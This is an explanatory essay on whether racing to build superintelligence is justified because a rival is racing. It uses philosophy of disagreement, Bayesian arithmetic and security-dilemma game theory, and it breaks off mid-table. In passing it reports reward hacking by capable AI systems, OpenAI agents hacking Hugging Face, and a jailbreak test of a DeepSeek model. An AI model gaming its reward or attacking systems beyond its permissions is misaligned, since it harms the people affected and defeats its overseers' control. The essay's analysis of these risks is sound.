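# The symmetry objection to racing because a rival is racing

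## What is the argument for racing, and what is the symmetry objection to it?

The racing argument is that a government or company is justified in building dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) fast because a worse rival would otherwise build it first. The symmetry objection is that the rival can make the same argument, so the argument justifies neither side, or leads both to disaster. American politicians and AI executives now make the racing argument mostly about China, and people made much the same argument about earlier weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

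The leading American AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. Many researchers fear a loss of control, in which advanced AI pursues aims its makers did not intend and nobody can stop it. Training is part of the difficulty. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that developers reward a system for behaviour that stands in for what they want, and that capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Small failures of control have already happened. For example, Benton (2026) cites the hundreds of OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, in a post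 that Smith (2026) reproduces in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*.

Only China has companies that come close to the American ones. The best American models were at least several months ahead in May 2026, by the estimates in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the company that makes the Claude models. The United States also has about nine times as much computing power for AI, according to Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*

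### The argument in five premises

In its American form the racing argument runs as follows.

1. Somebody will build superintelligence, or something close to it, in the foreseeable future.
2. If the United States does not build it first, China will.
3. A Chinese victory would be worse than an American one.
4. American racing lowers the chance of a Chinese victory.
5. The danger that American racing adds, above all the danger of losing control, is smaller than the evil it averts.

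The conclusion is that the United States is permitted to race, and perhaps obligated to. This is a lesser-evil justification, which means a defence of a harmful or risky act on the ground that every alternative is worse, so people who use it don't have to believe that racing is safe.

As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct it in *Against racing to AGI*, the case for racing also assumes that whoever controls AGI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for world domination. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at all mental work.) This assumption makes the stakes look so high. Without it, coming second would seem much less terrible, since the loser might still catch up.

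A little arithmetic shows what a defender of racing has to estimate. Suppose that the contest can end in three ways: American victory, Chinese victory or loss of control. Let D be how much worse a Chinese victory would be than an American one, and L how much worse loss of control would be than an American victory. If racing lowers the chance of a Chinese victory by d and raises the chance of loss of control by r, then racing is the lesser evil only when

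d × D > r × L.

Suppose D is half of L and racing cuts the chance of a Chinese victory by 20 percentage points. Racing is then worthwhile as long as it adds no more than 10 percentage points to the risk that humans lose control. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The calculation also leaves out a fourth ending, in which nobody builds superintelligence. A defender of racing needs the first two premises to rule that ending out.

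The quantity d is harder to estimate than it looks, because China will react. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, distinguishes the claim that the United States can soon build AI this powerful from the claim that trying to is its best option even if rivals do the same. The first claim implies the second only if rivals don't react.

### Three American statements of the case

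Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made one of the most influential versions of the argument in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compared the resulting advantage to that of the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and killed between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqi soldiers while losing 292 of its own. He argued that China could compete by building power supply faster than the United States and by stealing algorithms from poorly guarded American companies. He also argued that a dictator with superintelligence could make the dictatorship permanent, because perfectly obedient machines would replace the soldiers and police who might otherwise turn on their ruler.

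Aschenbrenner argued that a two-year lead would let the United States pause for some months at a critical point to work on control, while a two-month lead would leave no margin. In the sum above, a big enough lead makes r small or even negative, so getting ahead improves safety as well as the chance of winning. But Aschenbrenner also granted that Americans with a short lead, fearing a Chinese breakthrough, would almost certainly race "no holds barred". Racing therefore improves safety only if China fails to keep up, and if China reasons the same way, it will do what it can to keep up.

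Anthropic's paper of May 2026 has the same structure but a milder remedy. Anthropic wants democracies to hold a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, chiefly by tightening controls on chip exports and by stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones without permission. Both measures slow China down more than they speed America up. The company warns that a neck-and-neck race would press firms in both countries to release models without prudent testing. To support its claim that a Chinese lead would be worse, it cites political evidence, such as automated surveillance in Xinjiang, and safety evidence from a test by an American government centre. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for American reference models. The test measured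 a real difference, but it concerns misuse by people and is little evidence of which country would keep control of a superintelligence.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now calls for companies and governments to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that work on safety can catch up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). But he also warns in that essay that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", a passage that Bauschard (2026) quotes and disputes in *The Race to What?*. In Amodei's view, democracies can therefore slow down only by as much as they are ahead. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. This reduces the racing argument to a minimum speed, set by the rival's pace. A cautious Chinese leader who accepted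 the same rule would set China's minimum by the American pace.

### The same argument with the names exchanged

Very little in the five premises is peculiar to the United States. A Chinese official could write:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence, or something close to it, in the foreseeable future.
2. If China does not build it first, the United States will.
3. An American victory would be worse than a Chinese one.
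4. Chinese racing lowers the chance of an American victory.
5. The danger that Chinese racing adds is smaller than the evil it averts.

The Chinese version of the argument has better evidence that the rival will build it first. American companies are ahead and have far more computing power, and American leaders say they intend to win. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

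The official would also have real reasons to fear an American victory. Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence could probably destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent before the rival could use it. He proposed that the United States, once sure of winning, offer China a deal that includes a guarantee of non-interference, but the United States could break that promise without consequence. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like a closing window. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find and combine software flaws by itself, alarmed a Chinese cybersecurity analyst. Anthropic quotes the analyst's complaint that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". Anthropic appeals to the same fear of a rival's model when it asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company had built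 one like it first.

One analyst's alarm is not government policy, and Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. The mirrored list shows that Beijing could make the same argument, but determining whether anyone in power there acts on it would require other evidence.

### Worse for whom?

The premise about whose victory would be worse can be read in two ways, and much of the dispute depends on which one a speaker means. The speaker may be ranking each side's victory by how bad it would be for everyone (a neutral ranking) or by how bad it would be for the speaker (a relative ranking).

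Opposite relative rankings can both be true. An American-led world might well be worse for China's rulers than a Chinese-led one, and a Chinese-led world worse for Americans. Opposite neutral rankings cannot both be true. If a Chinese victory would be worse for humanity as a whole, then an American victory would not be. (Both rankings can be false, if the two victories would be equally bad.)

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly distinguish a self-interested case for racing from a moral one. The self-interested case requires less, since a state needs to show only that losing would be bad for itself. The moral case requires the neutral ranking, in which the racer's victory must be much better for the world.

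American statements of the argument tend to mix the claim that an American win would be better for the United States with the claim that it would be better for the world. Amodei's phrase "for the United States and the world" covers both. Aschenbrenner appeals to one side's interest when he writes of the free world's survival, but in the same chapter he also tries to rank the possible winners neutrally. He says that the right values are unknown, and that free societies are the safer winners because they leave room for experiment and for correcting mistakes. A Chinese citizen could accept that reason or dispute it on its merits, which nobody could do with a bare preference for one's own country.

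### Four objections that share a name

People who answer the racing argument with "the other side could say the same" may mean any of four things.

Some critics mean that an argument open to both sides must be unsound, that is, it must have a false premise or a conclusion that does not follow. With neutral rankings, the argument cannot be sound for both sides, but it may still be sound for one. Two people can claim the same house in the same words when only one of them holds the deed. With relative rankings, the argument might be sound for both sides as advice about self-interest. The critic then has to show that self-interest does not entitle a state to endanger everyone else.

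A more modest complaint is that a rival's belief that it would be the safer winner is almost no evidence that it would be, because rivals nearly always believe this whether or not it is true. Suppose that American officials would be 95% likely to think their side the better winner if it were, and 90% likely if it were not. An observer who began at 50% should then move only to about 51% on learning that the officials think so. Self-interest makes the problem worse. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry, which profits from it. The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026), in an open letter published by *Transformer*, admits to years of "motivated reasoning" about the dangers of AI, believing whatever allowed the work to go on. He was writing about the risks of his own research, not about foreign rivals, but the temptation is similar.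 The complaint rules out sincere conviction as evidence, but not surveillance records or test results, which an outsider can check.

Others accept that each side has reasons to race but object to the combined result. If China responds to an American race by racing too, and this restores the old odds of victory, d falls to zero. The added danger of losing control remains, and Chinese haste increases it. Mateusz quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who calls this a "suicide race", in which both parties lose massively if either crosses the finish line. Benton says competition puts the same pressure on companies, pushing each to spend too little on safety because falling behind would be too damaging. Bengio told the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 that none of its members would choose the resulting threat.

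Defenders of racing can reasonably reply that each government or company chooses only between racing and stopping alone, not between a world where both sides race and one where neither does. The harm that two racers do together therefore does not settle what one of them should do when the other will not stop. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) argues against the view that careful AI companies must stop regardless of what the others do. If nobody can arrange a worldwide pause, Alexander would have those companies stay ahead and use their lead for safety research at the last moment.

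The last of the four objections is that each side's racing makes the other's premise true. "If we do not build it, China will" can mean that China will race whatever the United States does, or that China will race if the United States does. Only the first reading supports an American race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Mateusz thinks that following this advice could well have started the race that the commission claimed to be answering. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum made the same point in 2025 and argued that no true race was yet under way, since governments invested little in the most advanced AI, talent moved freely between countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models. Some of that evidence is now out of date, since Anthropic reported that Chinese companies seemed to be moving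 away from open release by May 2026.

The disagreement over China's intentions affects policy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to reach an international agreement. The country would resume research only if talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race no matter what, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Under this plan, the United States would find out whether the premise about China is true before acting on it.

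### Symmetry of reasons and symmetry of behaviour

The complaints about soundness and evidence concern a symmetry of reasons, in which both sides have equally good or equally bad grounds for racing. When both sides race out of fear of each other, whoever is right, there is also a symmetry of behaviour, which is the subject of the complaints about joint disaster and self-fulfilling fear.

If the neutral ranking favours the United States beyond reasonable doubt, the charge that the argument is unsound fails against Washington. But if Chinese leaders sincerely believe the reverse, they will race just as hard, and the risk of losing control will be as high as if both sides had equally good grounds. States can frighten each other into such a contest without either being the aggressor, which scholars of international relations call a security dilemma. To slow the contest, the United States would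 have to change what Chinese leaders expect it to do, and better arguments about the merits of democracy may not help with that.

Suppose both governments have equally good grounds to fear each other, but China, for reasons of its own, is not racing. If the United States raced because it believed China was racing, it would be mistaken, and it might lead China to start.

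## If both sides can make the argument, is it unsound?

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Validity depends only on an argument's form, so swapping the names "United States" and "China" can't change it. Soundness also depends on the facts, which may differ between the two countries. If two people claim the same house using the same argument, their arguments may both be valid, but only the argument of the person who holds the deed is sound.

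The American and Chinese versions of the racing argument share a moral premise, that the lesser evil is permissible, and a forecast, that somebody will build superintelligence. To refute both versions at once, a critic has to show that something they share is false, and swapping the countries' names doesn't show that.

The exchange does show that at least one government would be wrong to race, if both are ranking the outcomes for everyone and racing adds any danger of losing control. Let D again stand for how much worse a Chinese victory would be than an American one. In the Chinese version of the calculation, the corresponding quantity is −D. Racing can therefore be the lesser evil for at most one side, and if the two victories would be equally bad, it is the lesser evil for neither. To find out which government would be wrong, somebody has to compare the countries.

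### When each side ranks by its own interests

If each government measures D by its own interests, D can be positive for both, and both may be right that racing serves them. They may also accept a great deal of danger. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang about the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. Officials who thought the same way about AI might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. Suppose an official thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as loss of control. If racing cuts the chance of that victory by 20 percentage points, then for that official it is worthwhile even if it adds 19 points to the chance of losing control.

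Someone in Kenya might expect to fare equally well whichever country wins. For this person, D is zero but loss of control is as bad as it is for anyone else, so any danger the race adds brings no offsetting benefit. They can understand why both governments race but have no reason to accept the risk.

To give outsiders a reason, a defender of racing has to argue for the neutral ranking. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention one such argument, that liberal democracies would be less likely to abuse such power because they would either leave other states mostly alone or spread democracy to them. Mateusz complains that advocates of racing seldom argue the point, and that they instead ask how American values can dominate the future, either assuming that those values are superior or not caring which values would be good for other countries.

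The self-interested argument might also be unsound for both sides. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is not in the interest of even the likely winner. A post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, points out that many people building AI very fast doesn't mean that going very fast is the best selfish strategy. Two rivals can make the same mistake about their own interests, and neither can correct it by watching the other.

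### The same rule for everyone

Many philosophers hold that moral judgements are universalizable, meaning that whoever makes one must accept it for anyone in relevantly similar circumstances. Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. The twentieth-century British philosopher R. M. Hare thought that universalizability followed from the meaning of moral words. If I say that you may not break a promise to me, but that I may break the same promise to you when our roles are exactly reversed, I have made a mistake in reasoning.

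The requirement that moral judgments be universalizable rules out the claim that America may race because it is America. But it allows the principle that a government answerable to its voters may race against one that is not, because that principle names no country. An American who accepts this principle must also accept that China may race against the United States if China held free elections and the United States were a dictatorship, and many Americans would readily accept that. Universalizability doesn't settle whether the two countries' circumstances really are similar, which is what the two sides disagree about.

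A purely selfish rule can also pass, since "Any state may endanger the world to avoid domination by a rival" applies to everyone equally. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it "certainly true" that whatever is right for one person is right for everyone in the same circumstances. But, as *Sidgwick on Practical Reason* (2001) explains, he concluded that this principle could not tell people which method of ethics to adopt. An egoist and a person who cares impartially about everyone can both accept it, because their disagreement is about what is good. A government that cares only about its own country can also be consistent, as long as it doesn't condemn its rival for doing the same.

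It also matters whether the rule concerns facts or beliefs. If a side may race when it sincerely believes it would be the better winner, then both sides may race, and each has to accept that the other may. At most one side may race if the rule requires it to actually be the better winner. But a government can apply that stricter rule only by judging itself, and both governments are likely to conclude that they qualify. Just war theorists face a similar gap between having a just cause and believing that one has it. The stricter rule's usefulness therefore depends on how well governments judge themselves.

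### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have studied a simpler case, in which two people of equal ability, or "epistemic peers", examine the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) describes two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One is confident that each diner owes $43, and the other that each owes $45. They have disagreed at many past dinners, and each has been right equally often. Christensen thinks that both should now treat the two answers as about equally likely. In a similar example, two watches of the same make, with equally good records, show 4:10 and 4:20. I have no reason to trust one of them more just because it is on my wrist.

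Christensen's rule is that each person should judge who probably made the mistake without relying on the disputed reasoning. A diner who says "it's $43, so you must have slipped" has assumed the answer. An American official does the same by arguing that Chinese leaders must have misjudged the stakes, since an American victory would be better. In *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism* (2011), Christensen defends the rule against the worry that it has unwelcome consequences.

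Elga (2006) reaches the same view in *Reflection and Disagreement*, using an example about horse races. Suppose that you and an equally good judge watch a long series of races, often disagree about who won, and never learn the results. If you were entitled to be 70% confident of being right in each disagreement, then over many disagreements you could become very confident that you were the better judge. Elga calls this absurd, because you would not have checked any of the results. A government that settled every dispute with its rival in its own favour could likewise credit itself with a record of good judgement without having checked whether it was right.

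However, Elga denies that people must give up their political convictions whenever intelligent people disagree. In Elga's example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, but also about whether humans have souls and how much rights matter in ethics, so Ann doesn't regard Beth as equally likely to be right about abortion. If Ann set aside all these questions, she would have no definite opinion about how reliable Beth is. American and Chinese officials are probably in a similar position, since their dispute about who should win involves disputes about individual rights, one-party rule and social order. On Elga's view, neither side has to move its opinion halfway toward the other's.

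*What does determining that a disagreement is not a 'peer disagreement' mean?* sides with Elga against Christensen and argues that nobody can judge impartially who counts as a peer. Betts (2023), in *Epistemic Peers, Disagreement, and Biased Judgment*, thinks that good judges of this are hard to find. If these papers are right, American and Chinese officials may both keep their convictions for the same reason.

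Being entitled to a belief is not enough to justify acting on it when the action harms other people. Christensen imagines two doctors who study the same patient and favour different theories of the illness. Each is about 65% confident in their own theory and 35% confident in the other's. One theory calls for an excruciatingly painful treatment. Christensen argues that it would be wrong for a doctor to accept that the evidence supports a colleague's opinion equally well and still prescribe the painful treatment. A government that races is in the same position as this doctor, and most of the people it puts at risk live abroad.

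In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly objects that this approach gives too little weight to the evidence itself. Suppose two people study the same evidence, and one gives a hypothesis 20% and the other 80%. If the evidence supports 20%, Kelly sees no reason for both to move to 50%, as though they had lost the evidence and remembered only each other's opinions. The person who read it correctly should move less, but should usually still move a little. Kelly's example is a mathematician who has found a correct proof that every colleague rejects. The mathematician should lose some confidence, because people can't be certain that their own reasoning is good.

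If the evidence strongly favours the United States, and American officials have read it correctly, Kelly's view allows them to stay fairly confident. An outsider who knows only that the two governments disagree has no such grounds for confidence. Kelly says that someone who knows only two opposed opinions of this kind can reasonably settle at 50%. A proof is also unusually strong evidence, and nobody has anything comparable about how either country would use superintelligence.

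### What a side's faith in itself is worth

Rival governments also differ from Christensen's diners in that each wants a particular answer. Christensen mentions that professors vastly overrate their own teaching and parents tend to overrate their children. If a mother insists that her son is the best violinist in the school and a friend who has often heard him play disagrees, the mother is probably wrong. When two parents each insist on their own child, both opinions are suspect, and it makes more sense to ask the conductor.

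Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how little a self-serving belief is worth. In the earlier example, officials would believe their own side to be the better winner with probability 0.95 if it were and 0.90 if it were not, and the observer's 51% came from this calculation:

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.475 ÷ 0.925 ≈ 0.51.

How far the belief should move the observer depends on the ratio of 0.95 to 0.90, which is about 1.06. If the ratio were exactly 1, officials would be equally likely to hold the belief whether or not it was true, and learning of it should change nobody's mind. If the observer then learns that Chinese officials believe the opposite, and the same probabilities apply to them, the two beliefs cancel out and the observer's confidence returns to 50%. An admission that the rival was the better winner would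 be more informative. Officials would make it with probability 0.05 if their own side were better and 0.10 if it were worse, so it should lower the observer's confidence in their side from 50% to 33%.

If ten officials had each reached the belief independently, the probability would rise only from 50% to about 63%. But officials of one government read the same briefings and have much the same interests, so the belief of ten may be little better evidence than the belief of one.

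By the same calculation, a side with good evidence should lose little confidence when its rival disagrees. Suppose an American official is 80% confident, on good grounds, and then learns that Chinese officials disagree. The official's confidence should fall only to about 79%, because Chinese officials would probably have disagreed whether or not the official was right. Their disagreement is much less informative than that of a friend who is good at arithmetic. The official has more reason to worry about where the 80% came from, and how confident someone from a third country would be after looking at the same evidence.

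These probabilities affect how much danger a government may accept. The earlier calculation allowed racing to add up to 10 percentage points to the risk of losing control, but it assumed that an American victory would certainly be better. Suppose instead that an American victory would be better with probability p, and that backing the wrong side would do as much harm as backing the right one would do good. The limit then falls from 10 points to 10 × (2p − 1). At 80% confidence, it is 6 points. At the 51% derived from officials' belief in themselves, it is about 0.2 points.

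### The safer company

AI companies make a version of the argument about each other. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015, partly because they feared that Google would control the technology. In 2021 Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, with safety as its stated purpose. At most one company can be right if each claims to be the safest.

In his November essay, Amodei makes the more careful claim that Anthropic's founders believed they could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which the company did not exist. Two companies can both be right about this, if each makes the industry safer, or both be wrong, so exchanging their names produces no contradiction, even on a neutral ranking. But the claim is hard to check, because nobody can observe what the industry would have been like without Anthropic.

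Amodei says the improvement should come about through a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that a leading company has more influence over the others but speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy on balance, and says the company has at times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

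A founder would probably reach this verdict whether or not it was true. David Karpf's criticism of Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) can be put in the same terms. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere and provisionally accepts him as the "less-bad-AI-guy". But Karpf writes that readers who already trust Amodei will see his September essay as responsible leadership, while those who distrust him will see more salesmanship. If a careful founder and an opportunist would both have written much the same essay, it is weak evidence of which one Amodei is. Karpf adds that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's public share sale.

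Acts and admissions that go against a company's interests are better evidence, because a careless company has more reason to avoid them. In September Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic had had incidents similar to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, though less severe. The admission is evidence of the company's candour, but also of weaknesses in its control of its models. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, employee-like access so that they could report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

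Karpf doubts that such evaluators would be independent. The government requires banks to accept supervisors, whereas Anthropic's evaluators would be there because Anthropic agreed to it. Karpf expects that evaluators earning a fifth as much as the employees at the next desk would eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company before its collapse. If evaluators would approve of a company whether or not it was safe, outsiders would learn as little from their approval as from the founder's. Outsiders would learn more from an evaluator whom a government appointed and paid, and whom the company could not remove.

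### Evidence that outsiders can check

Defenders of racing can reply, with good reason, that they don't need to appeal to anyone's faith in themselves, because there is independent evidence about governments and safety records. In another version of Christensen's restaurant example, one friend says that each diner owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. The other friend can dismiss that answer without claiming to be better at arithmetic, because comparing a share with the total is a very reliable check, whoever does it. Similarly, people in any country can find out whether a government holds competitive elections, and they can repeat a safety test on a model that anyone can download.

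Suppose the safer side would pass some test with probability 0.8 and the less safe side with probability 0.2. An observer who was 50% confident that one side was safer should become 80% confident after seeing it pass. Any number of sincere declarations from its government should move the observer far less. The test evidence is just as strong if the rival makes the same argument, because a Chinese official who repeats the American case word for word doesn't improve a Chinese model's test result.

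Interested parties can still misuse real evidence by reporting it selectively. If a government made fifty comparisons and published only the three it won, the published results would be nearly worthless, because it would have had something to publish whichever side was better. Outsiders can reduce the problem by choosing the comparisons before anyone knows the results.

The evidence also has to be relevant to what would happen after a victory. Records of elections and safety tests describe current governments and models, but the premise about the worse winner concerns a government with more power than any has ever had. Mateusz warns that winning could concentrate power in a small group, the American government and the AI's creators, and so erode the democracy that the race was meant to protect. American elections today support the neutral ranking only to the extent that they would still constrain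 the government after it won.

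## How do two states that fear each other end up in a race neither wants?

Two governments can end up racing even when both would prefer that nobody raced. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). A group that lives alongside others with no authority above them has to worry about attack, so it gathers power to protect itself. Its neighbours then feel less safe and prepare for the worst, which gives the first group more to worry about.

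The historian Herbert Butterfield described a similar predicament in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950). He wrote that people in wartime see only the enemy's sins. Historians often find long afterwards, he wrote, that each side was half right, that one was perhaps too wilful and the other too proud, and that the situation had set them at cross-purposes.

### Where the fear comes from

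A government cannot be sure what its rival wants. In *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, Booth and Wheeler (2008) point out that officials can never fully know what their foreign counterparts are thinking, and that those counterparts also keep secrets and sometimes deceive. Even well-founded trust in a rival's present leaders may not last. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) notes that leaders who are content with what their country has cannot guarantee that their successors will be.

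A state's weapons rarely show whether it intends to attack or defend itself, because most weapons can do both. Jervis contrasts states with householders, who can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone but burglars. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut them off from their colonies. Even missile defences can look threatening. The administration of George W. Bush said that its missile defences would stop a limited attack from a country such as Iran or North Korea. According to Booth and Wheeler, critics abroad replied that the United States could combine these defences with its own nuclear missiles in a disarming first strike.

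States also fail to see how threatening they look to their rivals. Sir Edward Grey, the British Foreign Secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was partly right, because Germany was building its fleet against Britain. But he says the British often forgot that their own navy could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel.

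In 1949 a senator asked Dean Acheson, the American Secretary of State, whether a country that planned no aggression had any reason to fear the new NATO treaty. Acheson said no and quoted the biblical proverb that the guilty flee when no man pursues. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection to the treaty proved Soviet guilt. An American official would make the same mistake by arguing that the United States would never abuse superintelligence, so only an aggressive China could object to the United States racing to build it.

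Butterfield called the inability to enter into the other side's "counter-fear" the irreducible dilemma, and saw no prospect that leaders would overcome it. Herz was more hopeful. According to *To put oneself into the other fellow's place*, a study of his thought, he believed two adversaries could learn to understand better what each saw as hostility in the other.

### Two games

Game theorists describe such rivalries with two simple games. In both, each state decides whether to arm without knowing its rival's decision. Suppose a state loses 10 if only its rival arms and gains 1 if only it arms. Any state that arms also pays the cost of arming. If neither arms, both score 0.

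If arming costs only 0.5, a state's scores are as follows.

| | Rival stays unarmed | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **State stays unarmed** | 0 | −10 |
| **State arms** | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The two states are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by arming, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a race. Two sensible players who play once will both arm and score −0.5 each, though each would have scored 0 if neither had armed.

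Arming may also cost much more, say 5.

| | Rival stays unarmed | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **State stays unarmed** | 0 | −10 |
| **State arms** | −4 | −5 |

This is a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained and arming if the other arms. Some writers call it a trust dilemma or an assurance game. The name comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau about hunters who will all eat well if everyone helps to trap a stag. If one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. All the hunters want the stag most, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others will chase the rabbit instead. With the scores in the table, a state should arm only if it puts the chance of its rival arming above 4/9, or about 44%.

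To assume that China will race whatever the United States does is to assume that it is playing a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt it would race only if it thought the United States was likely to. (Both tables leave out the danger that a racer loses control of its own AI, which makes racing less attractive.)

### How a little doubt spreads

It is hard to see why sensible leaders of two states in a stag hunt would race if they knew each other's preferences. Jervis partly blamed leaders who do not understand the security dilemma. But the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2004) prove in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that leaders who understand it perfectly can still race if each has a small doubt about what the other wants.

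In this model, each state knows how much it dislikes arming but not how much its rival does. A leader who enjoys the prestige of new weapons dislikes arming only a little, while one who would much rather spend the money on fighting poverty dislikes it a lot.

Call the cost c and the chance that the rival arms p. With the same numbers as in the tables, a state that arms can expect to score (1 − p) − c, and a state that stays unarmed can expect −10p. Arming is therefore the better choice when

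c < 1 + 9p.

Suppose both sides know that a state's cost of arming is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. A state whose cost is below 1 will arm even if it is certain that its rival won't, so p, the probability that a state arms, is at least 0.10. But when p is 0.10, any state with a cost below 1.9 should arm as well, which raises p to 0.19. The cutoff then rises to 2.71 and p to about 0.27. The next step takes p to 0.34, and it keeps rising until it reaches 1.

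The leaders can reason through these steps before anyone has built anything. Each state had a 90% chance of being content to stay unarmed next to an unarmed rival, yet every state arms.

Fewer states arm if low costs are rarer. If costs run evenly from 0 to 12, p, the probability that a state arms, starts at about 0.08, climbs to 0.15 and then 0.19, and settles at one third. At that point, only states with costs below 4 arm. One state in six has a cost above 10 and would stay unarmed even if it were sure that its rival would arm.

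Baliga and Sjöström exclude states that reluctant, but the doubt can stop spreading in their model too. Suppose that all costs are below 10 but low ones are rare, so that the chance of a cost below c is (c/10)². Only 1% of states would then arm regardless, and p can settle at about 1.2%. It can also settle at 1, because every state would still arm if it were sure its rival would. With the same numbers, Baliga and Sjöström's general rule is that doubt must spread to everyone if the chance of a cost below c is at least c/10 for every value of c.

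Nobody knows how such costs are distributed among the leaders who might govern the United States or China, so the model cannot predict whether the two will race. It does prove that a race can start without either side wanting one, but the proof requires both sides to be in doubt. If both knew for certain that one of them preferred restraint, the doubt would not have to spread, so a convincing reassurance from one government to the other might be enough to prevent a race.

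### Whether talking helps

Baliga and Sjöström find that talks can work if they take place before states decide whether to arm. Every state wants its rival to stay unarmed, so even a state that plans to arm has a reason to claim to be peaceful, which makes such claims hard to believe. Talks can still work because states differ in how much they want to know what the rival will do.

In the model, states differ in how much arming costs them. "Very tough" states have the lowest costs and plan to arm, while "normal" states have high costs and would much rather not. States of both types say they are doves, because that gives them the best chance of an unarmed rival. "Fairly tough" states fall in between and want above all to do whatever the rival does. They say they are hawks, because they can then predict from the rival's message whether it will arm. If both states say they are hawks, neither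 arms, but if only one does, both arm. If both say they are doves, the normal states stay unarmed and the very tough ones arm.

Talks of this kind cut the chance of a race from certainty to nearly zero if the states that would arm regardless are rare enough, though even one in ten may be too many. Normal states still run a risk, because one of them will occasionally trust a very tough state that has called itself a dove. The two economists show that talks cannot remove this risk without making a race certain again.

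Their example of a false dove is Hitler, who signed an agreement in 1935 limiting the German fleet to 35% of the size of the British one, and later broke it. Ronald Reagan, by contrast, began as a hawk who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later reached successful arms control agreements with it.

Talks don't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side already knows that the other will arm. The belief that the first country to build AGI will gain a decisive strategic advantage is dangerous in itself because it can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If arming alone gained 6 rather than 1, a state whose cost of arming is 5 would want to arm even against an unarmed rival.

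### Attack, defence and AI

After describing the security dilemma, Jervis asks why we are not all dead. Part of his answer is that the dilemma varies in strength, and he traces much of the variation to two conditions.

Whether two states that fear each other end up in a race depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. When defence is stronger, a state that feels threatened by a rival's build-up can restore its safety with a smaller one. The rival can then respond with a build-up that is smaller still, and the race dies down. When attack is stronger, waiting for clear evidence of what a rival is doing is dangerous, because a state might already have lost by the time it has that evidence.

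The other condition is whether other countries can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. A line of forts, for example, cannot be used to invade anybody. If countries can tell the difference, a state that is content with what it has can protect itself without alarming its neighbours, and it will have some warning if one of them starts to build offensive weapons. Jervis combines the two conditions into four possible worlds.

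| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
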